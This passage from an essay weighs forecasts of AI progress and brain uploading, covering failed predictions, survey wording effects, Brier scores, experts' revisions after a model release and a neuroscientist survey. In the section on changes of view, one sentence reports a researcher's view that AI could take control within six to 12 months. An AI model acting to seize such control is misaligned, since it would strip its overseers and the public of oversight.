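Mitchell collected many of the failed optimistic forecasts. More cautious ones appear in Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars.

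| Forecaster | Outcome | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can | by 1980 | Did not happen |
| Claude Shannon, 1961 | A robot not far from those of science fiction | by 1976 | Did not happen |
| Shane Legg, 2008 | Human-level AI | mid-2020s | Disputed |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million fully self-driving Teslas | 2020 | Did not happen |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, 2024 (median) | AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 | Happened in 2026 |
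| LEAP experts, spring 2026 (median) | Models do 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success | end of 2026 | Models passed 3 hours in April |

A few years after Shannon, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that the problems of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation is a vague period, but even a long one had passed by the end of the 1990s. Legg's forecast was much better. If Chen and colleagues are right that current models have human-level intelligence, it was correct almost to the year, though the ARC Prize Foundation would say it was too early.

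Sceptics have fewer failures of this kind partly because they seldom give dates. When Larson wrote in 2021 that nobody knew how to engineer a basic conversation, he was describing the present, and ChatGPT came out the next year. Also in 2021, Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected. She made no forecast, so she wasn't wrong, but two of her three examples dated quickly. Five years later, millions of people talk to chatbots and driverless taxis work in several cities, though household robots are still unreliable.

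According to Todd, former Google head Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". The Riemann proof appeared 16 months later.

The researchers' median of 2054 is harder to score, because a median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes earlier. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. In 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that include the Riemann hypothesis, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put it at about 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less:

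- 81% scores (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04
- 50%, a coin toss, scores 0.25
- 30% scores 0.49

The doubters' forecasts scored worse than a 50% guess would have, but one event can't show that they are bad forecasters, since events with a 30% probability happen three times in ten. It matters more that most forecasters also guessed too low on other questions. Todd, a LEAP panelist, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. These errors are not independent, because faster progress in AI would cause all of them at once, but they show that most forecasters expected slower progress.

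Todd finds that only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an anonymous website, seems to contradict him. It counts four misses among five settled forecasts, including Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one hit was a forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the site selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, and it counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that is off by decades.

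The oldest failed forecast on the site is Geoffrey Hinton's, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Even a capable program can't replace a profession until hospitals, regulators and patients accept it. Most forecasters allowed for such delays and correctly expected that AI would not yet have had a large effect on total employment or economic output. AI's abilities have recently grown faster than most forecasters expected, but its effects on jobs have come more slowly than the boldest forecasters predicted.

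### How wording and respondents change the answer

In October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues conducted the largest published survey of AI researchers, which first appeared in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2,778 respondents, who had all published at leading AI venues, gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047 if science continued undisrupted. That date was 13 years earlier than the answer to the same question in 2022.

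The survey also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet it is 69 years later. The wording may explain the gap, because "occupation" may make people think of nurses and judges, while "task" suggests something more like a test. Quoting only one of these dates can make the same researchers look like optimists or sceptics.

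The newest LEAP survey of timelines, from April and May 2026, defined AGI more precisely. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a system would have to outperform the top 10% of specialists at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The median date was 2050, three years later than in the 2023 survey, even though this target is in most respects easier than that survey's target of beating people at every possible task. Lee contrasts the LEAP survey with the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction.

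Readers can also misunderstand a carefully worded question. LEAP asked its panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" progress had come closest to reality. The average answer was 23%, and the institute's report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will. The institute corrected the report after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

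Critics of language models often cite a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Because the question didn't ask about timing, someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method to achieve AGI by 2030. It is also unclear what would count as a current approach today, now that developers have added so much reinforcement learning to the older method of training bigger models on more text. The survey is evidence that most researchers doubted scaling alone would be enough, but it does not show that they thought current systems differ in kind from general intelligence.

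Forecasts also depend on who is asked. When LEAP asked when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their own field. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that even the 25 leading researchers interviewed disagreed about whether AI that improves AI would cause runaway progress.

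### Changes of view after Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that when journalists asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, Altman, the chief executive, had told a podcast that AGI was "an irrelevant marketing term", according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026). These remarks are very weak evidence of what Astra can do, because neither is a measurement and both men have a product to sell.

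Chollet's change of view is more informative, because he had made a forecast and had no stake in OpenAI's success. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revisits his 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. In February 2026 he expected leading models to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. Astra did so about six months after the benchmark's launch. He responded that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated", as quoted in a Hacker News thread that begins with a comment by intenex. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI, but gives no year.

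The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has changed its mind twice. In January 2026, according to Voss, its member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI from 2027 to 2034. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This means a system so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The main reason for the forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That estimate is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

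A superhuman AI researcher would not need to be general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, explains that people expect such a system to quickly build more general ones, so it could lead to general intelligence as a research tool. He thinks it is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027. He also warns against mixing up forecasts of different milestones. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an AI podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking control within six to 12 months.

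Other people kept their views. Goertzel, who in 2023 had doubted that improving language models would lead to AGI, has used Astra. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who had declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, still thinks so. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, still expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

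According to *AGI Forecasting*, LeCun held in January 2026 that language models lack even a cat's grasp of the physical world. Planning was among the abilities he credited to cats but not to models, so Astra's planning in unfamiliar games weakens the comparison. The difficulties of household robots still support his view. Mitchell thought in 2021 that AI would probably keep alternating between booms and "winters", when funding and interest collapse. No winter has come since, but she didn't say when one would. She has more recently argued that an AI's success at one task is a poor guide to its success at others, which is consistent with everything Astra has done.

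### What neuroscientists think of uploading

Few surveys cover uploading. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, conducted between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the rest had contributed to a conference on computational neuroscience.

Most of them, 70.5%, agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strengths of those connections. They agreed much less about whether anyone could read a memory from a preserved brain. The survey asked them to imagine that technicians had perfectly preserved an animal's brain with chemicals and cold, which keeps its structure but stops all activity. These were the median probabilities:

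| What would be possible in theory | Probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| An emulation that reproduces the animal's memory-based behaviour, using recordings only from other animals of its species | 40% |
| The same emulation, with recordings from the animal itself | 62% |

The 41% figure is a misleading summary because the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the typical neuroscientist was fairly confident one way or the other. The first two medians are also oddly close, since emulating a brain would need far more information than decoding a few memories. Perhaps many respondents thought a preserved brain keeps either nearly everything or nearly nothing, or perhaps they were guessing. The rise to 62% fits the experience with worms and flies, where wiring alone left out much of what a model needed.

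The median respondent gave a 50% chance of a worm emulation by 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. The human date is imprecise because the survey offered no options between 2095 and 2125, or between 2125 and 2150. Still, it is more than 70 years later than Schons's hope of a human emulation by the late 2040s. The survey defined an emulation by whether its behaviour matched the original's, so none of these answers concern consciousness or whether the person would survive.

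Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others responded, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited this bias. Kendziorra works for a foundation devoted to preserving people after death, so he has a stake in favourable answers. The memory specialists' median estimate for decoding was 30%, against 50% for the others, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

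### How much weight to give them

Forecasts deserve the most weight when the outcome is near and measurable and the forecasters have a track record. LEAP's predictions of next year's benchmark scores are useful, especially if readers allow for the panel's recent tendency to underestimate them. But a forecaster who has been too cautious for two years can still overcorrect, and Kokotajlo's dates show how much one person's estimate can change within a year.

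Dates for AGI deserve much less weight because they depend on definitions, and a change of wording can shift them by decades. The failed predictions of the 1960s don't show that today's optimists are wrong, because optimists can now point to measured trends that Simon and Shannon lacked. Experts have recently underestimated AI, but mostly in mathematics, software and revenue, so this doesn't show that the remaining problems will soon be solved. An expert's reasons for saying that a method will never work matter more than the number of colleagues who agree.

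Forecasts of uploading have almost no track record. The earliest of the neuroscientists' median dates, for the worm, is 2045. Their answers are good evidence that their field has not worked out which physical details store a memory, but weak evidence about when anyone will copy one.
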